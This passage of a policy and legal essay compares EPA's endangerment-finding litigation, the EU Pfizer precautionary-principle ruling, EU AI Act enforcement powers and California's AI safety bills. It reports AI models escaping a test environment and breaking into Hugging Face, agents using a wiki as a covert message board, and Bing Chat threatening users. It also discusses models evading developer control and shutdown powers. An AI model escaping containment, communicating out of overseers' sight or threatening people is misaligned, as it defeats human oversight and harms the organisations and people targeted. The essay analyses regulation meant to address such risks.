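EPA's argument could also justify leaving every source of a problem unregulated if each source is small. If 25 sources each produced 4% of the emissions, a regulator could call it futile to control any one of them, although together they would produce all the emissions. AI developers can likewise argue that restricting one company's model is pointless while its rivals offer similar ones. The argument is stronger for AI in one respect, because an attacker needs only one unrestricted model, whereas every ton of carbon dioxide avoided slightly reduces warming.

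### The lawsuits so far

Seventeen health and environmental groups filed the first challenge on 18 February 2026, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026). A coalition that included 24 states, ten cities and five counties followed, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). Another 25 states, led by West Virginia and Kentucky, asked to join the case on EPA's side.

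The challengers' main procedural complaint is about the futility analysis. An agency's final rule may differ from its proposal, but only in ways the public could have anticipated, which lawyers call a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. In April, both the states and the environmental groups petitioned EPA to reconsider the rule and take comments on new technical analyses that they said it had done after public comment closed, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. In court, some of the challengers also want EPA to hand over two versions of its responses to comments, the one that existed when it announced the rule and the one it finished afterwards.

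This complaint looks strong, since the same court had thrown out EPA's order for tests on quail because the agency kept its reasons in unpublished files. But it may not decide the case. Under the Clean Air Act, a procedural error matters only if there is a substantial likelihood that the rule would have changed significantly without it. In 2012 the judges used this test to dismiss a complaint that EPA had bypassed its Science Advisory Board. If the court accepts that section 202(a) does not cover climate change, EPA will not need the futility analysis, and mistakes in producing it will probably not matter.

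The case has moved slowly. In April the court put off setting a timetable for the main arguments until it had dealt with preliminary motions, according to an order quoted in Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026). A group of young people asked the court to suspend the repeal in the meantime, and the car industry's main trade group opposed the request. In late July many of the other challengers asked for a 30-day pause so that EPA could act on the April petitions. Menton suspects them of delaying the case until a new administration can restore the finding in 2029.

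On 5 October 2026 the court refused both requests. It held that the young people had not met the "stringent" requirements for suspending a rule, but did not decide whether the repeal is lawful. It gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their written arguments and left the dispute over EPA's records to the judges who will hear the case. The repeal therefore remains in force, and a ruling on its legality is unlikely before 2027. In Bloomberg Government's *EPA Endangerment Rollback Primed for Lengthy Legal Road Ahead* (2026), analysts said the dispute was almost certain to reach the Supreme Court. None of the five justices in the *Massachusetts* majority still sits on that court.

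### What judges now decide for themselves

Two changes in the law since 2012 affect any agency that relies on broad precautionary language. The first is the end of *Chevron* deference, the rule from a 1984 case that judges had to accept any permissible agency reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court abolished it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now find the best reading themselves. They may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it when the law was new and has kept to it since. EPA can hardly claim such consistency on greenhouse gases, because it asserted power over them in 1998, denied it in 2003, used it in 2009 and denied it again in 2026.

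*Loper Bright* weakens the 2009 finding less than one might expect, because the earlier rulings did not depend on deference. Stevens called the definition of an air pollutant "unambiguous", and the D.C. Circuit called EPA's reading of the Act "unambiguously correct". Scalia, by contrast, wanted to defer to EPA in 2007, when it argued that it had no power to act. EPA is now making a similar argument but is no longer entitled to deference.

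*Loper Bright* also does not change the deference judges give to an agency's findings of fact and predictions. Congress can still give an agency discretion, and judges then decide how far it extends and check that the agency has used it reasonably. As an example, the Court cited a water-pollution provision that depends on "the judgment of the Administrator" of EPA. The phrase "in his judgment" in section 202(a) seems to give EPA the same kind of discretion.

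EPA's futility argument combines a prediction of how much warming American vehicles will cause with a reading of the Act that lets EPA do nothing if that amount is small. The judges may well defer to EPA's prediction if they accept how it was produced, but they will decide for themselves whether EPA has read the Act correctly, because that is a question of law.

The other change is the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected EPA's 2015 plan to move electricity generation away from coal. It held that an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" to exercise a power of vast economic and political significance, and that a merely plausible reading of a statute is not enough. The threshold for significance remains vague. The Court considers factors such as the measure's cost, the political controversy around it and whether the agency is claiming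 a new power under an old law.

Stevens answered an early version of this argument in 2007. EPA had cited a 2000 decision in which the Court refused to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Stevens replied that the tobacco ruling avoided a ban that Congress could not have intended, whereas EPA would only limit emissions, after allowing for cost and for time to develop the technology. Congress had also passed a series of tobacco laws on the understanding that the Food and Drug Administration had no such power, but it had passed no comparable laws on greenhouse gases. These are good answers, but they may not satisfy a Court that applies the later, stricter doctrine.

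EPA could prove beyond reasonable doubt that greenhouse gases are harming Americans and still lose in court if the judges decided that "air pollution" in section 202(a) does not cover them. The phrase "may reasonably be anticipated" determines only how much proof EPA needs, not what it may regulate. Opponents of a well-supported finding can also dispute the agency's authority more easily than its evidence. In 2025 EPA attacked the climate science and provoked a fight over the panel's report. By 2026 it had found it could reach the same result without the report.

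A ruling that EPA lacks authority would also last longer than one based on procedure or futility. If the courts reject the repeal because EPA hid its modelling, the agency can publish the modelling, take comments and try again. If they uphold it on futility alone, a later administration can present better figures. But if the Supreme Court decides that section 202(a) does not cover climate change, no future head of EPA can revive the finding, whatever the evidence, unless Congress changes the law. EPA is already extending the argument about authority to other sources. On 14 September 2026 it repealed the 2024 carbon standards for power plants. It also proposed to remove all the remaining greenhouse gas standards for them, arguing that the Act does not authorise any, according to *EPA Power Repeal Draws New Court Challenges* (Jones, 2026).

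An agency that used an old consumer-safety or communications law to keep a frontier model off the market would be vulnerable to the same objection. The measure would be expensive and politically contested, and the Congress that wrote the law could not have had AI models in mind. Congress could remove most of that legal risk by specifying the models and kinds of harm that concern it and the orders the agency may give. It could also say whether the agency may act when a restriction would reduce the danger only slightly.

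## Antibiotics in animal feed and the European test for AI models

American judges look to each statute to decide whether regulators may act on incomplete evidence. The European Union has a general rule, the precautionary principle, which lets EU institutions take protective measures before scientists know whether a health risk exists or how large it is. The EU's treaties mention the principle only under environmental policy, but its courts also apply it to health. The leading case on how much evidence the principle requires concerned an antibiotic in animal feed. The same requirements would probably apply if the European Commission, the EU's executive, withdrew an AI model because it might be dangerous.

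### The ban on virginiamycin

For many years farmers added small doses of antibiotics to feed because this made animals grow faster on less food. Scientists had warned since the 1970s that bacteria in the animals could become resistant and that this resistance could spread to people. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union banned four of the eight antibiotics then on sale as feed additives. European Voice (1999) put the industry's likely loss of revenue at €180 million a year.

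The case against one of the four, virginiamycin, began in Denmark. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, recounts that the Danish Veterinary Laboratory warned of resistance to virginiamycin and the rest of its class of antibiotics, the streptogramins. Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins, so the laboratory saw no acute threat to public health, but it worried that the drugs might no longer work by the time doctors needed them. Denmark banned virginiamycin, and the Commission asked the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition for an opinion.

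In July 1998 the committee answered that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify the ban. It said a full risk assessment required figures on how much resistance was passing from livestock to people. A week later Denmark submitted a study on live rats with new evidence that such transfer could happen. The committee replied only that the study contained no new information. The Council banned virginiamycin anyway, as an interim measure it could reconsider after further research.

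The committee and the Council were partly answering different questions. The committee had considered whether there was an immediate danger in one country, while the Council was concerned with the whole EU and with the drugs doctors might need years later, so someone could accept the committee's whole opinion and still support the ban.

### What the court required

Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court. In June 1999 the president of the Court of First Instance refused to suspend the ban during the case, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh the protection of public health, according to a press release from the court (1999). The full chamber upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002).

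The judges ruled that a preventive measure may not rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning conjecture that nobody has verified scientifically. Officials also may not aim for zero risk, because nobody can prove that an additive will never do harm. But they do not need conclusive evidence that the risk is real or that its effects would be serious. *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), a companion ruling on another of the four antibiotics, adds that the scientific data available at the time must adequately support the risk.

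This minimum is close to Judge Wald's "more-than-theoretical" standard for chemicals. But meeting her standard justified only an order to run tests, while similar evidence in *Pfizer* justified taking a product off the market.

The European judges partly made up for this by imposing procedural requirements. Before acting, officials must obtain a scientific risk assessment that is as thorough as the circumstances allow and covers both the probability and the seriousness of the harm. The experts who carry it out must be excellent, independent and transparent. Officials then decide how much risk society should accept, because scientists have no democratic mandate to do so. Officials may reject the experts' opinion, but they must explain why, with reasoning at least as scientific as the opinion.

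Pfizer argued that Danish doctors were treating the relevant infections successfully, that new antibiotics could replace any that stopped working, and that resistant bacteria infected only patients with weak immune systems. The judges answered that resistance had appeared around the world and was virtually irreversible, that doctors benefit from having several antibiotics available, and that protecting vulnerable patients was a legitimate aim. They also pointed to three studies supporting a link between virginiamycin in feed and resistance in people, and held that the Council did not have to wait for better studies or for the harm to occur.

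The ruling is least convincing on the rat study. The judges held that the committee's one-line dismissal was not a proper scientific opinion, and that a second body's analysis did not count because the body was not independent and did not publish its work. The newest evidence had therefore reached the Council without proper independent review. The judges excused this because they thought the Council already knew enough to judge the study itself. They treated the case as exceptional, so a regulator could not safely count on the same leniency.

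In *Alpharma* the judges went further and upheld the ban on bacitracin zinc even though the committee had never given an opinion on it. Research on related antibiotics was enough for the Council to treat the class as a group.

The two companies also argued that a ban was out of proportion to the evidence. EU law requires institutions to choose the least onerous suitable measure, much like the "least burdensome" rule under which a US court overturned EPA's asbestos ban. But the European judges asked only whether the ban was "manifestly inappropriate", and decided that it was not. The two laws used almost the same words, so the evidence needed for a ban depended on how closely the judges reviewed the regulator's decision.

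### Objections to the principle

The precautionary principle, read strictly, can forbid every option. The court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), reports a claim that antibiotics in feed also prevented some animal diseases. Without these additives, more animals might get sick and farmers might treat them with more antibiotics. A rule against taking any uncertain risk would then prohibit both the additives and the ban. Sunstein is the best-known critic to make this argument.

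The version in *Pfizer* avoids this objection because it allows officials to act but does not oblige them to. They choose by comparing probabilities and consequences, though the principle gives them little help in doing so. For example, it allows the Council to ban virginiamycin on this evidence but does not determine whether the Council should.

Critics also say that the principle ignores what people lose when regulators keep a useful product from them. For an AI model that finds security flaws or speeds up medical research, the loss could include lives. Defenders can reply, correctly, that proportionality requires officials to count such losses, but a court that intervenes only against manifestly inappropriate measures will rarely make them count carefully.

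Defenders have a better reply, which is that officials cannot correct every mistake. The Council could let virginiamycin back on the market, but it could not make resistant bacteria vulnerable again. Under the break-even rule, the longer resistance would last, the lower the probability needed to justify the ban. The industry's €180 million a year is a rough measure of what the ban cost. Assume that the ban halved the expected harm and that resistance would cost hospitals €500 million a year. If the resistance disappeared after one year, the ban would be worth having only if the yearly chance of resistance were above 72%. If it lasted for 30 years, the total harm would be €15 billion, ignoring discounting, and the break-even probability would fall to 2.4%.

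In November 2026 two groups that advise the Commission applied similar reasoning to AI. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* recommends letting lower-risk uses develop faster and requiring stronger testing and safeguards for uses that are highly autonomous or hard to reverse.

The argument from reversibility has limits, because an interim ban may become permanent. The EU did not readmit virginiamycin, and in 2006 it also banned the remaining antibiotic growth promoters.

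Forrester and Hanekamp (2006), in *Precaution, Science and Jurisprudence*, argue instead that officials claim to respect scientific opinion but let policy drive their final assessment of the risk. Forrester had been Pfizer's barrister and was continuing an argument he had lost. Policy did decide the outcome, but the judges had openly said that it should once the science had shown a risk. The criticism is stronger when applied to the judges' handling of the rat study, where they relaxed the scientific requirements themselves.

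### The AI Act's triggers

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission powers over general-purpose AI models and attaches different evidence requirements to different measures:

| Provision | What officials must have | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Article 51 | More than 10²⁵ operations used in training, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | Extra duties for models with systemic risk |
| Article 90 | The scientific panel's "reason to suspect" a concrete identifiable risk | The Commission may investigate |
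| Article 92 | Too little information to judge compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate | The Commission may test the model |
| Article 93(1)(b) | "Serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation | The Commission may request safeguards |
| Article 93(1)(c) | Only that the measure is "necessary and appropriate" | The Commission may request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

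According to the European Commission's online edition of *Article 51*, a model above the computing threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", without any finding that it is dangerous. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The consultancy EY (2025) explains that the provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk because of a specific characteristic. The Commission decides whether the provider has substantiated this argument, so the burden of proof is on the provider. The Commission can also designate models that the presumption does not cover.

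Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete identifiable risk at EU level. It can also send one when it suspects that a model meets the conditions in Article 51, even if it has not identified a particular danger. The implementing rules on EUR-Lex require the alert to set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and to have the support of at least a simple majority of the panel.

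Article 92 lets the Commission test a model itself or have outside experts do so, and demand access for that purpose. The Commission can start an evaluation in response to an alert, but it does not need an alert to do so. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can request safeguards under Article 93.

The evidence required rises with each step except the last. Article 93 requires a "serious and substantiated concern" only for safeguards. For restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, the harshest measures available, it requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate. Congress did the opposite in the original Toxic Substances Control Act, which required the most evidence for the most burdensome restriction.

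Although the Act uses the word "requests", the Commission can enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a structured dialogue normally comes first, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

### How the Commission has used its powers

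The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not delay these powers. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

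The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, most of which had not already been in informal contact with the office.

By then the Commission had more urgent reasons to ask questions. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to a Chinese business news report (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In September OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board,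 and the Commission said the company had filed an incident report. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

The scientific panel, whose members the Commission appointed in June, then helped to write further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes this work but mentions no qualified alert. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter urging EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. This suggests the Commission had taken none of these steps by late November.

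### Would the triggers satisfy the Pfizer rule?

EU judges have yet to rule on these powers, but *Pfizer* gives a fair idea of what they might accept.

The computing threshold would not justify banning a model. Under *Pfizer*, a risk assessment must address the probability and seriousness of harm, and the amount of computation used in training measures neither. The definition of high-impact capabilities has a similar fault because it only compares a model with competing models, and a model that could help someone make a pathogen does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one.

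The threshold is much easier to defend as a reason to impose testing and reporting duties. In *Alpharma*, the court let the Council act against a whole group of antibiotics based on research into some of them, and the AI Act does something similar with large models. The Act also imposes a milder burden and lets each provider try to show that its model is different. The comparison is imperfect because related antibiotics share a known route to resistance, while two models trained with equal computation may have quite different abilities.

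A qualified alert about a "concrete identifiable risk" would probably meet the *Pfizer* minimum, since that wording excludes pure conjecture and independent experts have to give reasons for the alert. But an alert is only a reasoned suspicion, so if the Commission withdrew a model based on an alert alone, the provider could object that nobody had assessed how likely or serious the harm was. The Act avoids this problem by using alerts to start an investigation.

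A "serious and substantiated concern" that follows an evaluation should easily meet the standard set in *Pfizer*. The Council banned virginiamycin after its own committee said the data did not justify a ban, whereas Article 93 requires the Commission to test a model before demanding safeguards. The quality of those tests is more likely to be a weakness. In *Pfizer*, the court excused an incomplete assessment because the science was missing and the risk was serious. A court might be less forgiving if the science was available but a unit of 36 people lacked the time to use it.

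*Pfizer* matters most for the power to withdraw a model, because Article 93 contains so little about the evidence required. If the Commission removed a model because it might be dangerous, judges would probably insist on a scientific assessment even though the text does not mention one. Proportionality also supports a demanding standard, since it would be strange to require a substantiated concern for a safeguard but accept weaker evidence for a recall. The Commission could also use a withdrawal to punish a provider that refused to supply documents. *Pfizer* would then matter less, because the Commission would be relying on the refusal and not on a prediction of harm.

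Two differences could make judges stricter with the Commission than they were with the Council. The virginiamycin ban was part of agricultural policy, where EU institutions have especially broad discretion. It was also general legislation, which is why Alpharma lost its claim to a hearing. An order against one company's model would be an individual decision, so the company could insist on being heard. The structured dialogue could serve that purpose, and the Commission would be unwise to skip it even though Article 93 makes it optional.

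The incidents of 2026 have made it harder to dismiss loss of control over AI as purely hypothetical. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, found that the Hugging Face break-in combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The experts did not predict a severe loss of control, but they refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety. The judges in *Pfizer* reasoned similarly about resistant bacteria. But to restrict a particular model, the Commission would still have to connect these findings to that model, as the Danish laboratory had to connect virginiamycin to the general worry about resistance.

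## California and the dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Lawmakers in California, where many of the largest AI companies are based, have argued since 2024 about whether the evidence justifies creating powers over AI models like those the European Commission already has and must decide when to use. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks in 2024 and signed a milder one in 2025. In November 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, he endorsed proposals that revive parts of the vetoed bill and in places go further. Much of the academic dispute about how much evidence AI policy needs developed around these bills.

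### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. They could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers assessed their own models and did not need official approval before releasing them. The state's Attorney General could sue developers that broke the rules.

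Newsom argued that the bill would curtail innovation, according to CalMatters (2025). In his veto message, he also objected that it singled out large, expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He complained that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

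Only the complaint about evidence is an argument for waiting, since the one about small models is an argument for a broader law. Others had argued for waiting more bluntly. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes an open letter to Newsom from Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, who saw "little scientific evidence of harm" of the kind the bill addressed. But if a law meant to prevent mass casualties succeeds, there will be no such evidence. Newsom was more careful, asking for evidence about risk and agreeing that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

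### The working group's advice

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academic experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They rejected the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence, and said policymakers should also use historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do great damage. The example makes their case look stronger than it is, because physicists have a well-tested theory of nuclear explosions and nobody has a comparable theory of what a frontier model will do. But it does show that a lack of harm so far does not prove a technology is safe.

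The group was lukewarm about thresholds based on computing power, because training methods keep changing and computing power does not reflect how people use a model. *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again* reports that the group thought such a threshold could serve as an "initial filter" to find developers that deserve closer scrutiny, but that risk evaluations and evidence of a model's effects in use should then carry more weight. The group also found "systemic opacity" about how companies obtain data and test their models. It recommended outside evaluations, legal protection for the researchers who carry them out, and whistleblower protections.

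### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". The law applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects whistleblowers and lets the Attorney General seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not let anyone stop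 a release.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

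"Foreseeable and material" specifies no probability. It sounds close to "may reasonably be anticipated", and perhaps to the "more-than-theoretical basis" that let EPA order chemical tests. But computing power and revenue trigger the duties, so no official first has to find that a risk meets this standard. The definition only determines which risks developers must assess and disclose, so its vagueness does little harm. The vagueness would matter much more if the same standard determined whether a model could stay on the market. The definition is also limited to single incidents, so it would exclude ten thousand separate AI thefts of $200,000 each, even though they total $2 billion.

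The Legislature said it passed SB 53 partly to gather information. According to the findings in *California SB 53* (2025), lawmakers wanted to track frontier AI development and alert the public to serious risks without burdening smaller companies, and they thought developers' voluntary reports were too inconsistent for that purpose. The state's technology department must also recommend updates to the law every year, according to a summary issued at the signing (Governor of California, 2025). In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma" in which regulating early may entrench bad rules but waiting may leave people exposed.

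But the law's main tool for gathering evidence had a flaw. Most of its categories of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, and nobody was hurt. A company could plausibly have argued that SB 53 did not require it to report such a break-in, even though this was the most informative kind of event a regulator could have learned about.

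### The recommendations of November 2026

On 18 September 2026, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), citing AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products. He asked state agencies to study a wider definition of reportable incidents, independent verification of companies' safety documents, evaluators based inside the laboratories, and a "kill switch" for frontier models. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) noted that these proposals revived parts of the bill he had vetoed.

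The agencies answered on 18 November, with advice from four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the proposals. The state, not the companies, would set baseline safety standards, and independent bodies would test models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

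Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Developers would have to show in advance that they could shut their models down, report critical incidents within 48 hours, and disclose how much computing power they used to automate AI development. None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly.

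Between the veto and these proposals, documented cases emerged of models escaping their test environments and attacking real targets. This was not the kind of evidence Lofgren's letter had demanded, and nobody had died in a catastrophe caused by a frontier model. The cases show containment failing, so they directly support wider incident reporting and a tested ability to shut models down. They give less support to a cap on recursive self-improvement, which rests on a prediction about what automated research would lead to. Politics may also have influenced Newsom, who is widely expected to run for president, so his change of mind is weak evidence that the new proposals meet any particular standard.

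### A high bar for rules that are hard to undo

The best-known academic case for demanding more evidence is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen co-authors. They wrote that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". They set four milestones: a taxonomy of risks, research on how much AI adds to each, a taxonomy of possible policies, and a blueprint that matches responses to circumstances.

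Their principle makes sense but is incomplete. Rules are hard to repeal once companies and officials have built their work around them, and a badly aimed rule can become obsolete. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026), two scholars of AI law, give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress wrote for home taping shortly before the personal computer made it mostly irrelevant. But the break-even rule also accounts for the size of the harm. If the standard of evidence rose only with the cost of a rule, a rule against an annoyance would need the same proof as an equally expensive rule against a pandemic.

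Casper and colleagues object that the milestones are too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have reached them. For example, a database of AI risks that already existed when the article appeared would arguably satisfy the milestone on taxonomy. Vagueness is a serious fault in a test for when government may act, because opponents of a rule can always say the work is unfinished.

Bommasani and a partly different group of co-authors returned to the subject in 2025 with *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in *Science*. They argued that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it, for instance by encouraging evaluations before release and monitoring harm afterwards. This brought their position close to that of their critics. Alondra Nelson, one of the original seventeen, was later among the four experts who advised California on its November proposals.

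### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the risk an AI model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and information. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks "relative to existing computer systems". The basic idea is sound, because taking away a chatbot doesn't protect anyone if it repeats instructions from a library book.

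The answer depends heavily on what one compares the model with. Suppose an amateur trying to make a dangerous pathogen succeeds 1% of the time with books and the internet, 2.5% with the best downloadable model, 4% with the best existing commercial model, and 5% with a new model.

| Baseline | Success without the new model | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Books and the internet | 1% | 4 percentage points |
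| The best downloadable model | 2.5% | 2.5 points |
| The best model on sale | 4% | 1 point |

All three figures are correct, but they suit different decisions. An order against the new model alone would leave attackers with the best model already on sale, so it would prevent only the last percentage point. A rule requiring safeguards from every commercial developer could at best push attackers back to the downloadable model, because nobody can recall existing copies. The comparison with books and the internet measures what AI has added in total, which a legislature needs to know when deciding whether the field requires a law at all.

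A developer naturally prefers to be compared with its rivals. If regulators always accept this comparison, risk can grow without any single release looking important. If ten successive models each added one percentage point, the amateur's chances would rise from 1% to 11%, and each developer could truthfully say that its own model added little.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information from a model if the public can already find it in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore cannot excuse dangerous advice by pointing to a competitor's chatbot. This baseline is sensible for a disclosure law that covers the whole industry. In a law that let officials withdraw a single model, it would overstate the benefit of a withdrawal, because other models might still provide the same information.

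For loss of control, the baseline risk is close to zero, because ordinary software does not find its own way out of a test environment. Nearly all of the risk is therefore marginal, meaning that AI adds it, and the argument that people could already do the same thing without AI is weak. Marginal risk is harder to calculate in cybersecurity, because models also help defenders find and repair flaws, and a fair estimate has to subtract the attacks they prevent.

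To measure marginal risk, researchers also need access to the model. They have to compare people who use it with people who do not, ideally before its release and with its safeguards removed. If a regulator must prove the marginal risk before it can require such a test, it needs evidence that only the test may provide. Congress tried to fix the same problem for untested chemicals.

### Tobacco, fossil fuels and fifteen goals

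Casper and colleagues argue that requiring strong evidence before regulating AI makes that evidence harder to gather, because the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure. And a clean record can mislead people about the risk of rare disasters, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before breaking up on its tenth in 1986. Even if each flight had carried a 10% chance of disaster, there would have been about a 39% chance of nine successes in a row.

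Casper and colleagues then compare the demand for evidence with older campaigns against regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". They print both passages beside one from Lofgren's letter about SB 1047 and invite readers to guess which is which. They add that five of *A Path*'s seventeen authors had industry affiliations the article did not disclose, including a vice president of Meta and founders of several AI companies. A later note said that some affiliations were unlisted but did not name them.

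The conflict of interest matters, and readers should have known about it. The similarity of wording proves much less, because people who sincerely lack evidence use the same words as people who are stalling. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry's call for more proof ignored a large body of research. In 2024 nobody had comparable evidence that AI would cause mass casualties. The tobacco parallel is more useful as an argument for disclosure. Tobacco companies knew more about their product than the public did and benefited from keeping it that way. That is a good reason to force AI developers to disclose what they know, though it does not show that what they know is alarming.

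Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly.

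"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists fifteen goals, most of which would require developers to document their models and practices. Developers would register their frontier models, describe each model's purpose and scale, assess its risks, have outsiders assess them too, plan how to reduce them, and monitor the model after release. They would also document their security, their computing resources and their procedures for shutting a model down. Regulators would receive these documents in full, and the public would get redacted versions. Courts could compare one developer's documents with another's. The remaining goals are government AI institutes, labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports. By the paper's count, in February 2025 the EU fully met nine of the fifteen goals and the United States only one. California has since enacted roughly half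 of the fifteen through SB 53.

Mandatory documentation also corrects companies' incentive to leave risks unrecorded. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may later use the document in court. A company that follows this advice will have little to disclose voluntarily. If companies had a legal duty to assess and record risks, failing to do so would be an offence.

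They may underestimate the drawbacks. A developer wrongly made to register a model does some extra paperwork, and they are right to call that harm negligible. But outside evaluators who work inside a laboratory with access to unreleased models create security risks and could delay a release. The distinction between process and substance also becomes less clear when a developer may not release a model until an evaluator has approved it.

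### When nobody knows the probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* and a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can use physics to estimate the chance of an asteroid strike. For an AI catastrophe there are no past cases to count and no established theory to calculate from, so forecasters rely on personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think the resulting estimates look more precise than they are. They argue that governments should prefer policies that would be worth having even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

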